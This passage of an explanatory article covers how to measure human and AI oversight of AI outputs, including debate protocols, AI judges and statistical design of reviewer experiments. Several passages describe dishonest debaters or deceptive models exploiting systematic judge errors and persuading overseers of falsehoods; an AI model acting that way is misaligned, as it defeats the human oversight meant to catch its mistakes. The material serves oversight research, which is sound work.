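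Scoring overseers against a hidden answer is a reasonable way to compare methods, and it quickly exposes ones that don't work. But it is hard to extend the results from questions that some people can answer to questions that nobody can. An error that a specialist understands is probably easier for a critic to explain, so experiments on such errors may overstate how well critique works on harder ones. The supply of suitable tasks also shrinks as AI systems overtake specialists. Finally, the hidden answer often covers only the conclusion. Kenton and colleagues note that their measure gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning.

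Expert panels can supply reference answers when there is no answer key, as the five chest specialists did in the large X-ray experiment. If a panel is wrong on 10% of two-choice questions, and its errors are independent of the judges' errors, measured accuracy equals 0.1 + 0.8 × true accuracy. A true gain of 10 points is then measured as 8, which is a tolerable distortion.

Errors that the panel shares with unaided judges are much worse. In the example below, the panel is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, and most unaided judges make the same mistakes.

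| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the panel is right, of 90 | 70 | 72 |
| Right where the panel is wrong, of 10 | 2 | 7 |
| True number right | 72 | 79 |
| Number agreeing with the panel | 78 | 75 |

The AI raises true accuracy by 7 points, but the experiment measures a loss of 3 because judges who correctly disagree with the panel count as wrong. Conversely, a harmful assistant will look helpful if it persuades both the panel and the judges of the same falsehood. Panels should therefore reach their opinions without seeing the assistant's output, so that it can't persuade them, although they may still make the mistakes that experts tend to make anyway.

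Radiology researchers can sometimes check judgments against later outcomes, as the MASAI researchers did when they counted interval cancers. Some AI outputs also have observable outcomes, such as whether a forecast comes true or a program crashes. But outcomes often become known only for the work that judges approve. Suppose judges accept 80 of 100 sound plans and 20 of 100 flawed ones, and an organisation carries out only the accepted plans. It will see 20 of the 100 plans it carries out fail, but it won't find out that its judges caught 80% of the flawed plans or rejected 20% of the sound ones.

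Radiologists face a similar problem when only patients with a suspicious scan get a biopsy. They can solve it by also following up a random sample of the other patients. Oversight experiments can do the same by running a sample of the ordinary code that overseers rejected, but this isn't practical for a plan that might do serious damage. Slow outcomes are also a problem because a new AI system will often have replaced the one in the study by the time the results arrive.

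The substitutes are most useful together. If an assistant improves accuracy on questions with hidden answers, questions that an independent panel has settled, and forecasts that can later be checked against outcomes, no single flaw in the reference answers can easily explain the result. These results still don't provide direct evidence about questions that none of the substitutes can settle.

### AI models as judges

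The number of decisions in an experiment is a poor guide to how much we can learn from it about judges in general. AI judges are cheap to run, so an experiment can include a very large number of their decisions. Carro and colleagues, for example, analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models.

The effect of debate also varied among Carro and colleagues' AI judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An experimenter who used one of these models in place of people could have concluded either that debate helps or that it hurts, depending on the model. The larger models could probably answer many of the questions from memory, which people could not, so even an accurate measurement of how debate affects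 these models may not apply to people.

Running the same model repeatedly doesn't create new judges. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge for eight verdicts on each solution and averaged them. This reduces random variation in one model's verdicts, which is useful for training, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. If the errors in m verdicts on the same case have a correlation of r, they carry as much information as

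effective number of verdicts = m / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

independent ones. With eight verdicts and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 1.5. Even a million verdicts would be equivalent to only 1.7.

Different models share errors too. *SLMJury* (2026) formed every possible jury of three from five strong AI judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge. If three judges were each right 89% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 97% of the time. Voting added so little because the judges often made the same mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, expanding AI panels from three members to seven also did not significantly improve accuracy. Discussion helped seven-judge panels drawn from a pool of five models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it did not help panels of seven copies of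 one model.

Treating AI judges as a random factor therefore makes little sense, but researchers often don't need to. A developer who trains a model with one particular AI judge wants to know how that judge performs on new cases, so the analysis should treat the judge as a fixed factor and the cases as random. The conclusions then extend to new cases but apply only to that judge, which is the scope Hillis and Schartz recommend for studies with very few radiologists. Researchers should not present such a result as evidence about human overseers.

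Researchers who want conclusions about people can still save money with AI ratings. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes having an AI model rate every item and people rate a random sample. Researchers use the sample to measure how far the AI and human ratings differ, then correct the overall average. Because they control the sampling, the corrected average is valid even if the AI is biased.

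The number of human ratings saved depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings predict. If R² is 0.7, a study that needs the precision of 200 human ratings can get it from about 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings. Adding more AI ratings can't reduce the number of human ratings needed below 200 × (1 − 0.7), or 60. Researchers have to estimate R² in a pilot study, and the formula has no term for differences between human raters. The method also treats human ratings as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that people and AI models share.

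In a related approach, UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* includes the grader's identity in a single regression to estimate both how good an AI system is and how AI graders differ from human ones. This can detect systematic biases, such as a preference for longer answers or for answers from related models, which repeated runs would not remove.

Simple agreement with people is a weaker check. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) criticises the usual measure, the percentage of identical verdicts, because it doesn't correct for chance. If a person and an AI each approve 80% of answers at random, they will agree 68% of the time.

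### Average accuracy, incentives and the worst case

Researchers disagree about how much the average accuracy of human judges matters for the safety of advanced AI. The best reason to measure it is that we can't determine from theory how people react to an argument. A protocol that doesn't help people with ordinary questions is unlikely to help them against a skilled deceiver, so a trial can eliminate bad ideas early. The first two debate experiments on reading comprehension ruled out short debates about stories that judges could look up.

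The main objection is that a protocol can score well without providing any oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. OpenTrust would be very accurate with today's mostly truthful models, but the judge would also accept every false answer from a dishonest one.

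They propose measuring the AI's incentive to tell the truth instead:

agent score difference = log(p) − log(q)

Here p is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI argues for it, and q is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI argues for that one. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, the difference ln p − ln q is about 0.29. In OpenTrust both p and q are 1, so the difference is zero.

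The objection has less force against the usual comparison between debate and consultancy. A simpler measure of the incentive is the share of true answers that judges accept minus the share of false answers they accept. This gap equals twice the judges' accuracy minus one, both when a consultant argues for the right answer half the time and when the two sides of a debate have equal opportunities. Michael and colleagues' accuracies of 74% for human consultancy and 84% for human debate therefore correspond to gaps of about 48 and 68 points, so debate scores higher on both measures.

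The two measures diverge when the AI is usually right. In Recchia and colleagues' Study 1, people were 71% accurate, which looks similar to human consultancy. But they accepted about 82% of the AI's correct answers and 62% of its wrong ones, a gap of only 20 points. This comparison is rough because the wrong answers came from different questions, which may have been harder. A proper measurement would have the AI argue for each answer to the same question, with different judges.

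Incentives also help explain Wells and colleagues' puzzling result. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct. A harsh judge who accepts 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones is right only about 50% of the time. A lenient judge who accepts 90% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones is right about 68% of the time. Yet the harsh judge gives the model a stronger incentive to answer correctly, because a correct answer is six times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, while the lenient judge accepts both at nearly the same rate.

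Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the agent score difference requires known answers and relies on current models lying when researchers tell them to. A model that had learned to deceive through training might lie much better. Their test used only 100 school-level maths problems and one AI judge. For experiments with people, the measure is a good supplement to accuracy, especially when the AI is right in most cases.

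Other researchers want protection against the worst case, which good average performance cannot provide. Showing with 95% confidence that judges fail on fewer than one case in a thousand takes about 3,000 independent cases with no failures. That result applies only to cases like those in the experiment, and a deceptive model could look for cases where judges fail.

Buhl and colleagues' debate safety case, a structured argument that debate training would produce an honest system, therefore relies on theory as well as experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) is part of the same research programme, which looks for protocols that guarantee correct human judgments on the widest possible range of problems. In the paper's protocols, debaters break a hard question into simpler ones until a person can answer what remains.

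These guarantees need an assumption about how often people are wrong, and assuming that they are rarely wrong is not enough. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by researchers at UK AISI, considers people who answer all but a small fraction of questions correctly. Suppose they are wrong on 2% of ordinary questions, and a debate depends on ten human answers. If errors are independent, all ten answers are right 82% of the time. But trained debaters may learn to ask more of the questions that people get wrong. If half of their questions are ones that people get wrong, all ten answers are right only 0.1% of the time. In an experiment on ordinary questions, the same judges would still be 98% accurate.

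The post suggests making the protocol robust to such errors by letting the critic overrule the human answers to a small, fixed fraction of questions. The other debater wins only if their argument still holds after those changes. In principle, an honest debater then has to find arguments that don't depend on a few fragile human judgments. According to the post, the rule works only if the fraction is measured over the right set of questions, because 2% of ordinary questions could still include most of the questions that come up in debates.

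People who favour human trials over guarantees argue, with good reason, that a proof about a debate protocol is only as reliable as its assumption about human error, and that only experiments can test that assumption. One reader of the post asked how to test it on questions without known answers. The reply was that teams of experts with more time can check some of the answers, and that developers could otherwise tolerate as many errors as possible without making the protocol useless. With the second option, developers would choose an error limit for convenience, without evidence that people stay within it.

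Carro and colleagues accept that their results concern the average case, because their debaters argued for fixed statements and could not search for claims that people misjudge. They cite theoretical work by Voudouris and others in which systematic errors by judges allow dishonest debaters to win. Human trials can come closer to that situation by using the questions that trained debaters ask. The UK AISI post points out that researchers can always observe these questions by running the debaters. They could sample the questions, give experts plenty of time to answer them, and measure how often ordinary judges are wrong, with judges and questions as random factors. The estimate would hold until the debaters had further training.

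## Designing an oversight experiment, from question to sample size

A well-designed experiment can answer a narrow question about oversight, though it can't show how people will cope with every future AI system. Suppose a company employs reviewers to decide whether AI-written answers to technical questions are correct, and wants to know whether they would make better decisions if they also saw an AI critique of each answer.

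### Narrowing the question

The company wants the result to hold for reviewers it has not yet hired, so it treats judges as a random factor. It recruits people who meet its usual hiring standard. Beginners may use critiques differently from practised reviewers, so the company trains the recruits for a day, with and without critiques.

Cases are a random factor too. The company samples answers that its model gave to real users in one month, taking at most one from each conversation so that no two cases are closely related. Specialists check every answer without seeing the critiques, and the company then picks equal numbers of correct and flawed answers. Flawed answers are rarer in its normal work, so it reports results for the two kinds separately and then calculates overall accuracy at the normal error rate.

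The study uses one version of the AI critic throughout, so the critic is a fixed factor. It writes one critique of each answer, and every assisted judge of that answer sees it. Differences in critique quality are therefore part of the case-by-condition variance.

In the comparison condition, the same reviewers work without critiques under the same time limit. The company also asks the critic for its own verdict on every answer. This takes almost no extra work and shows whether assisted reviewers do better than the AI alone.

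Finally, the company needs to choose the smallest gain worth detecting. Unaided reviewers are right about 75% of the time, so a gain of 6 percentage points would remove about a quarter of their mistakes. The company decides that a smaller gain wouldn't justify the time spent reading critiques. Hillis and Schartz recommend starting from the smallest difference that matters in practice, working out the resources needed to detect it, and revising the plan if it requires too much. They generally prefer this to planning around the effect seen in a pilot, which can leave a study too small to detect a smaller but still useful effect.

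A study planned this way is also informative if it finds no significant gain. With a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval extends about 4 points either side of the estimate, so any estimate below 2 rules out a gain of 6. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) had a less precise estimate in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*. They gave 12 database tasks to 20 people. Half wrote the queries by hand, and the other half checked and edited queries written by GPT-4o. Accuracy was 64% by hand and 46% with the AI, but the 18-point gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

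### Accuracy, AUC or a proper score

Reviewers in the invented study first accept or reject an answer, then give the probability that it is correct. Gallas describes the same two steps for radiology, a decision about the patient followed by a score. The company can calculate several measures from the two responses, but it should choose the main one in advance.

Accuracy is the right choice here because the company acts on the reviewers' decisions. Sensitivity and specificity should also be reported, since critiques might only make reviewers more suspicious. These two estimates will be less precise than overall accuracy because each uses half the cases.

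The AUC would be better if the company used the probabilities to rank answers, for example to send the tenth rated least likely to be correct to a specialist, or if a researcher cared only about how well people tell good answers from bad ones. But the AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so a reviewer who gives every flawed answer a 90% chance of being correct and every correct answer 95% has a perfect AUC and would still mislead anyone who took the probabilities literally.

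If the probabilities themselves matter, the company needs a proper score, meaning one that people maximise on average by reporting what they really believe. One example is the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, on which Michael and colleagues based their judges' scores. Suppose a reviewer is 70% sure that an answer is correct. With base-2 logarithms, the expected score for reporting 70% is

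0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) = −0.88

If a reviewer believes an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, reporting 70% gives the best expected score under a base-2 logarithmic rule, −0.88. Reporting 95% gives −1.35, and reporting 50% gives −1. A score equal to the probability assigned to the true outcome isn't proper, because the same reviewer would expect 0.58 for reporting 70% and 0.70 for claiming to be certain.

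A proper score can get worse while accuracy improves. Suppose unaided reviewers are right 75% of the time and always report 75% confidence in their verdict. With critiques they are right 80% of the time but report 95% confidence. Their average log score falls from −0.81 to −0.92 because they are now very confident even when they are wrong. The log score is a good main measure when such mistakes are the biggest danger. It is negative infinity if a reviewer gives the truth a probability of zero, so the experimenter has to limit answers to a range such as 1% to 99%. The Brier score is also proper and doesn't need a limit, but it penalizes very confident mistakes less.

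If the experiment uses a proper scoring rule, the answer scale should include 50%, because people who are completely unsure would otherwise have to misreport their beliefs. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people for their beliefs on a scale from 0% to 100% before and after they saw an AI response, but excluded 50% because they wanted everyone to take a side. They also asked people which side the AI had taken, and many of those who moved away from the AI's position had misunderstood it. The company could ask reviewers the same about each critique, which would help it distinguish unclear critiques from unpersuasive ones.

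The experiment should also record time. In Ipeirotis and Zheng's experiment, people with the AI finished each query about 31% faster, so both groups produced similar numbers of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the AI and 4.2 without it.

### Four layouts

The next decision is which judges read which cases. Let J be the number of judges, K the total number of cases and N the number of readings in each condition. The variance of the assistance effect is 2 × [ … ] in every layout, but the terms in the brackets depend on the layout.

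| Layout | Terms in the brackets |
|---|---|
| Fully crossed: every judge reads every case in both conditions | judge-by-condition / J + case-by-condition / K + residual / N |
| Counterbalanced: every judge reads every case once, half of them with help | judge-by-condition / J + case-by-condition / K + (judge-by-case + residual) / N |
| Blocks: each group of judges has its own cases and reads them in both conditions | the same as fully crossed, but K counts the cases in all the blocks |
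| One case per judge: each judge gives one reading, and each case appears equally often in both conditions | case-by-condition / K + (judge + judge-by-condition + judge-by-case + residual) / N |

These terms match those Judd and colleagues give for the same designs, except for how they code the conditions. Radiologists call the block layout a split-plot design.

In the earlier invented example, 20 judges read the same 30 cases with and without help, and the standard error was 4.5 points. Now divide those judges into four blocks of five and give each block its own 30 cases. Every judge still makes 60 readings, but the study covers 120 cases instead of 30:

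2 × [0.0025/20 + 0.02/120 + 0.12/600] = 0.00098

The standard error falls to 3.1 points without any extra readings. Ten such blocks, with 50 judges and 300 cases, reduce it to 2.0 points, which gives about an 86% chance of detecting a 6-point gain. If all 50 judges read the same 30 cases instead, the number of readings would be the same, but the chance of detecting that gain would be only 32%.

Chen, Gong and Gallas (2018) proved in *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* that blocks make AUC estimates more precise by a similar amount. Using blocks requires more cases with verified answers.

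The table below compares layouts that all use 1,200 readings. The calculations use an assumed judge variance of 0.005 and an assumed judge-by-case variance of 0.01, neither of which was needed in the earlier example.

| Layout | Judges | Cases | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 20 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Counterbalanced, one reading per case | 20 | 60 | 3.7 |
| Four blocks, both conditions | 20 | 120 | 3.1 |
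| Four blocks, one reading per case | 20 | 240 | 2.9 |
| One case per judge, few cases | 1,200 | 30 | 4.2 |
| One case per judge, many cases | 1,200 | 600 | 2.3 |

With 30 cases, recruiting 1,200 people to judge one case each is hardly more precise than having 20 people judge them all. With 600 cases, the one-case layout is the most precise in the table, but the company must train 1,200 reviewers for one judgment each. This layout suits short tasks for untrained volunteers, or tasks where one case would affect how people judge the next.

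Researchers can also give each reader a separate set of cases. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 radiologists each read a different set of 30 prostate scans with and without AI, four weeks apart. They read half of the scans with AI first and the other half without it first. This design covers the most cases for a given number of readings. But because only one radiologist reads each scan, researchers can't tell whether a mistake came from a difficult scan or a weak reader. The design also requires many verified cases, 480 in this study.

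Judges and cases should go into blocks at random. If the blocks are existing groups, such as offices that each review their own customers' questions, Judd and colleagues advise treating the block as a random factor. The number of blocks then also limits precision.

### When judges can read each case only once

The standard errors of 3.1 and 2.0 points are for a design in which every judge reads every case in both conditions. Reviewers may well remember an answer's flaw longer than radiologists remember a scan, so the company decides on one reading per case.

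If it keeps the ten blocks of five judges and 30 cases, each judge now reads 15 cases with a critique and 15 without. There are half as many readings, and the judge-by-case variance no longer cancels:

2 × [0.0025/50 + 0.02/300 + (0.01 + 0.12)/750] = 0.00058

The standard error rises from 2.0 to 2.4 points, and the chance of detecting a 6-point gain falls from 86% to 70%. With four blocks, the standard error would be 3.8 points instead of 3.1.

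But each judge is also doing only half as much work. The company can use the time saved by merging the blocks in pairs, which makes five blocks of ten judges and 60 cases. Each judge reads 60 different cases once, half of them with critiques. The study again has 50 judges, 300 cases and 3,000 readings, and its standard error is

√(2 × [0.0025/50 + 0.02/300 + 0.13/1500]) = 0.020

or 2.0 points, with a power of about 84%. For the same total work, giving up the second reading costs almost nothing.

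Why ten judges per block? Five of them read each case with the critique and five without it. Fewer readings per case would let the company afford more cases, but each case also costs money to verify. The cheapest number of readings per case in each condition is

√[ (n × judge-by-condition + judge-by-case + residual) / case-by-condition × V / 2 ]

where n is the number of readings each judge makes in each condition and V is the cost of verifying a case, measured in readings. If verification costs as much as five readings, this is √[(30 × 0.0025 + 0.13)/0.02 × 2.5], or 5.1. If it costs as much as one reading, about two are enough, and if it costs as much as 20, the company should use about ten.

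Reviewers who work in both conditions may learn from the critiques what to look for, which would improve their unassisted readings and make the benefit look smaller. The company could give each reviewer only one condition, but then general differences between reviewers would no longer cancel out. With 25 reviewers in each condition, the standard error would be 3.0 points and the power about 51%. Using the variances from the MRI study and about 135 patients, Hillis and Schartz needed 20 radiologists in separate groups, compared with eight when each radiologist read both kinds of scan. The company therefore keeps both conditions for everyone, mixes them in random order, and plans a secondary analysis of each reviewer's first session, when reviewers have had less time to learn from critiques.

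### A mixed logistic model

A right-or-wrong answer needs a model that can't predict an accuracy above 100%. The usual choice is a logistic model, which works with log-odds. An accuracy of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and the log-odds are ln 3, or 1.10. For this study the model is

log-odds of a right answer = a + b × A + judge + case + A × (judge slope + case slope)

A is +½ for an assisted reading and −½ for an unassisted one.

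- a is the average log-odds, midway between the two conditions.
- b is the average assistance effect.
- The judge and case terms are intercepts, for differences in skill and difficulty.
- The slopes let the benefit of critiques vary between reviewers and between answers.

The intercepts and slopes are random, so the analyst estimates their variances. There is no separate residual because the model already treats each answer as a chance outcome. With one reading per case, the analyst can't estimate judge-by-case variation either. In lme4, a package for the R programming language, the model is `correct ~ A + block + (A | judge) + (A | case)`, where `block` adjusts for differences in difficulty between blocks. This notation also allows intercepts and slopes to be correlated, as they would be if weaker judges gained more from assistance.

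If A were coded 0 and 1, the judge intercepts would describe differences between reviewers in the unassisted condition only, as Judd and colleagues point out. They also warn that the model has to match the layout of the experiment. Some published analyses treat items that everyone shared as if each participant had a separate set, which in effect ignores variation between items.

This model suits the invented study better than DBM or OR because it uses each reading directly, handles missing ones, and can include other information, such as whether the answer was flawed or how many cases the judge had already seen. OR is better for the AUC when every judge reads every case in both conditions. It is also safer with only five or six judges, because its degrees of freedom account for the uncertainty in generalizing from so few. The usual tests of a logistic model assume large samples and give too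 many false positives with so few judges. For the AUC in a block design, Chen and colleagues validated Gallas's iMRMC software.

The R-universe package *MRMCbinary* also analyzes sensitivity and specificity, using conditional logistic regression. It only handles fully crossed studies, so it wouldn't work here.

Researchers have to convert the result from log-odds to percentage points and report the starting accuracy, because the effect of a given change in log-odds depends on where accuracy starts. An effect of 0.44 log-odds raises accuracy by 11 points from 50%, but by less than 2 points from 95%.

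Suppose the average log-odds are 1.37 without critiques and 1.81 with them, and the random parts have a combined variance of 1.6 in each condition. Converting these log-odds directly gives 79.7% and 85.9%, the accuracies of an average reviewer on an average case. The average accuracy of all reviewers on all cases is lower, because accuracy can't go above 100%, so very easy cases raise the average by less than very hard ones lower it. Dividing the log-odds by √(1 + 0.346 × variance) before converting them gives a good approximation of this average. Here the divisor is 1.25, and the average accuracies are 75% and 81%, a gain of 6 points.

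A common mistake is to add 0.44 to the log-odds of the observed 75% and convert back, which gives 82.3% and a reported gain of more than 7 points. The safest method is to have the software draw many judges and cases from the fitted model, predict the judges' accuracy in both conditions, and average the differences.

### Planning by simulation

The variance formula gives a quick answer for simple designs. To check the power of the logistic model itself, the company can simulate the whole study. The online tutorial *power analyses* lists the steps as creating the design, simulating data, running the statistical model and doing this many times. For this study:

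1. Create 3,000 rows, one for each reading, with its judge, case, block and condition.
2. Draw a random intercept and slope for every judge and every case, using variances from a pilot.
3. Calculate the chance of a right answer in each row, with b set to give a 6-point gain, and draw right or wrong at random.
4. Fit the planned model and record whether the effect is significant.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.

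With 1,000 repetitions and a true power of 80%, the power estimate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The company should also run the simulation with b set to zero. If many more than 5% of those runs are significant, the planned test produces too many false positives for this design.

A simulation is realistic only if it includes realistic variation. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used simulation to plan two experiments on AI that shows which features led to its prediction. They calculated that 340 people, 85 in each of four conditions, would give 82% power to detect a small interaction between the type of help, the true answer and whether the AI was right. In the first experiment, each person classified ten emails from a pool of 30 as legitimate or fraudulent. Accuracy was 76% without AI and 81%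 to 83% with the three kinds of AI help, and all three gains were statistically significant.

Their analysis has random intercepts for people and emails, but no random slopes. If the benefit of AI varied between emails as much as it varies between cases in the invented study, the pool of 30 emails would by itself contribute a standard error of 3.7 points. A researcher who left this variation out of a simulation would wrongly conclude that enough participants could make up for any shortage of emails.

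Researchers also need to plan for losing more participants from one condition than the other, as happened in Bogani and colleagues' second experiment, on photographs of birds. The team had to exclude 38% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and 130 of the 196 people who failed a check were in the condition without AI. The researchers suspect that people in that condition had no reason to read the on-screen text, so they missed the instructions hidden in it. To keep the groups large enough, the team stopped assigning people fully at random after the first 400. The results were the same when they analysed only those 400, but such uneven losses could easily have biased the comparison. In the company's study, excluding a reviewer removes both their assisted and unassisted readings, so the two conditions still contain the same people.

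### Allowing for an uncertain pilot

The company can estimate the variances from a pilot. Suppose ten reviewers each judge the same 40 answers once, half of them with critiques. If the true variances are those used so far, the estimate of the case-by-condition variance will be about 0.02, with a standard error of 0.01. The judge-by-condition variance is much harder to estimate because the standard error, about 0.004, is larger than the true value of 0.0025. The estimate would be zero in roughly three pilots in ten.

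A company that believed a variance estimate of zero would expect 93% power from its five blocks, when the actual power is 84%. Even if the pilot's estimate were exactly right, its 80% upper confidence limit would be about 0.0086. If that were the true variance, five blocks would give only 65% power, and the company would need eight to get back to 84%.

It is hard to tell whether a variance of 0.0086 is realistic, but Hillis and Schartz give a way to translate it. The judge-by-condition variance is half the variance of the judges' true gains, so

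judge-by-condition variance = (range of the middle 95% of judges' gains / 3.92)² / 2

With an average gain of 6 points, a variance of 0.0086 means that 95% of reviewers would have true effects between about −20 and +32 points. The company may doubt that reviewers with the same training differ this much. A variance of 0.0025 corresponds to a range from −8 to +20. If the company plans for a 40-point range, from −14 to +26, the variance is 0.0052. Five blocks would then give 75% power and six would give 83%, so the company chooses six blocks, with 60 reviewers and 360 cases.

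A simulation can account for this uncertainty more fully by drawing new variances for each run from the range that is plausible given the pilot. This gives the average power across that range. For example, if judge-by-condition variances of zero, 0.0025 and 0.0086 were equally likely, five blocks would have an average power of 81%. The company should also look at the spread, because in this example there is a one-in-three chance that power is only 65%.

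Pilots often have gaps because some reviewers don't finish. Wen and Gallas (2023), in *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs*, show how to estimate the variances of a numerical score from incomplete data. If judges read the same cases in both conditions, the analyst subtracts one score from the other and splits the differences into an average, a part for the judge, a part for the case and a residual. The method uses whichever pairs of readings exist. If each judge reads a case only once, the analyst has to model the scores themselves, with separate terms for judges, cases and conditions. The method would be useful if the company had chosen the log score.

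After three blocks, the company could also have an analyst re-estimate the variances and add blocks if the variances are larger than assumed. The analyst would not look at the average effect of the critiques, because stopping when it becomes significant would produce too many false positives. Bogani and colleagues also recruited in batches, but between batches they checked only how many participants met the inclusion criteria.

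### What to preregister and report

The company should preregister:

- the populations of judges and cases, the version of the AI, the comparison condition, and whether the conclusion will cover new judges, new cases or both;
- the main measure and the smallest gain that matters;
- the layout, the assumed variances and the simulation code;
- the rules for excluding judges or readings, and for adding blocks;
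- the statistical model, including its random slopes, and what to use instead if it doesn't fit.

When the study is finished, it should report:

- the gain in percentage points with a 95% interval, whether or not it is significant;
- results for correct and flawed answers, and for cases where the critic was right and wrong;
- the accuracy of the critic alone, and the time reviewers took;
- the number of judges and readings excluded, by condition;
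- every estimated variance, which Hillis and Schartz say researchers rarely publish although others need them to plan new studies;
- the individual readings, labelled by judge, case, condition and date, so that other researchers can repeat the analysis.
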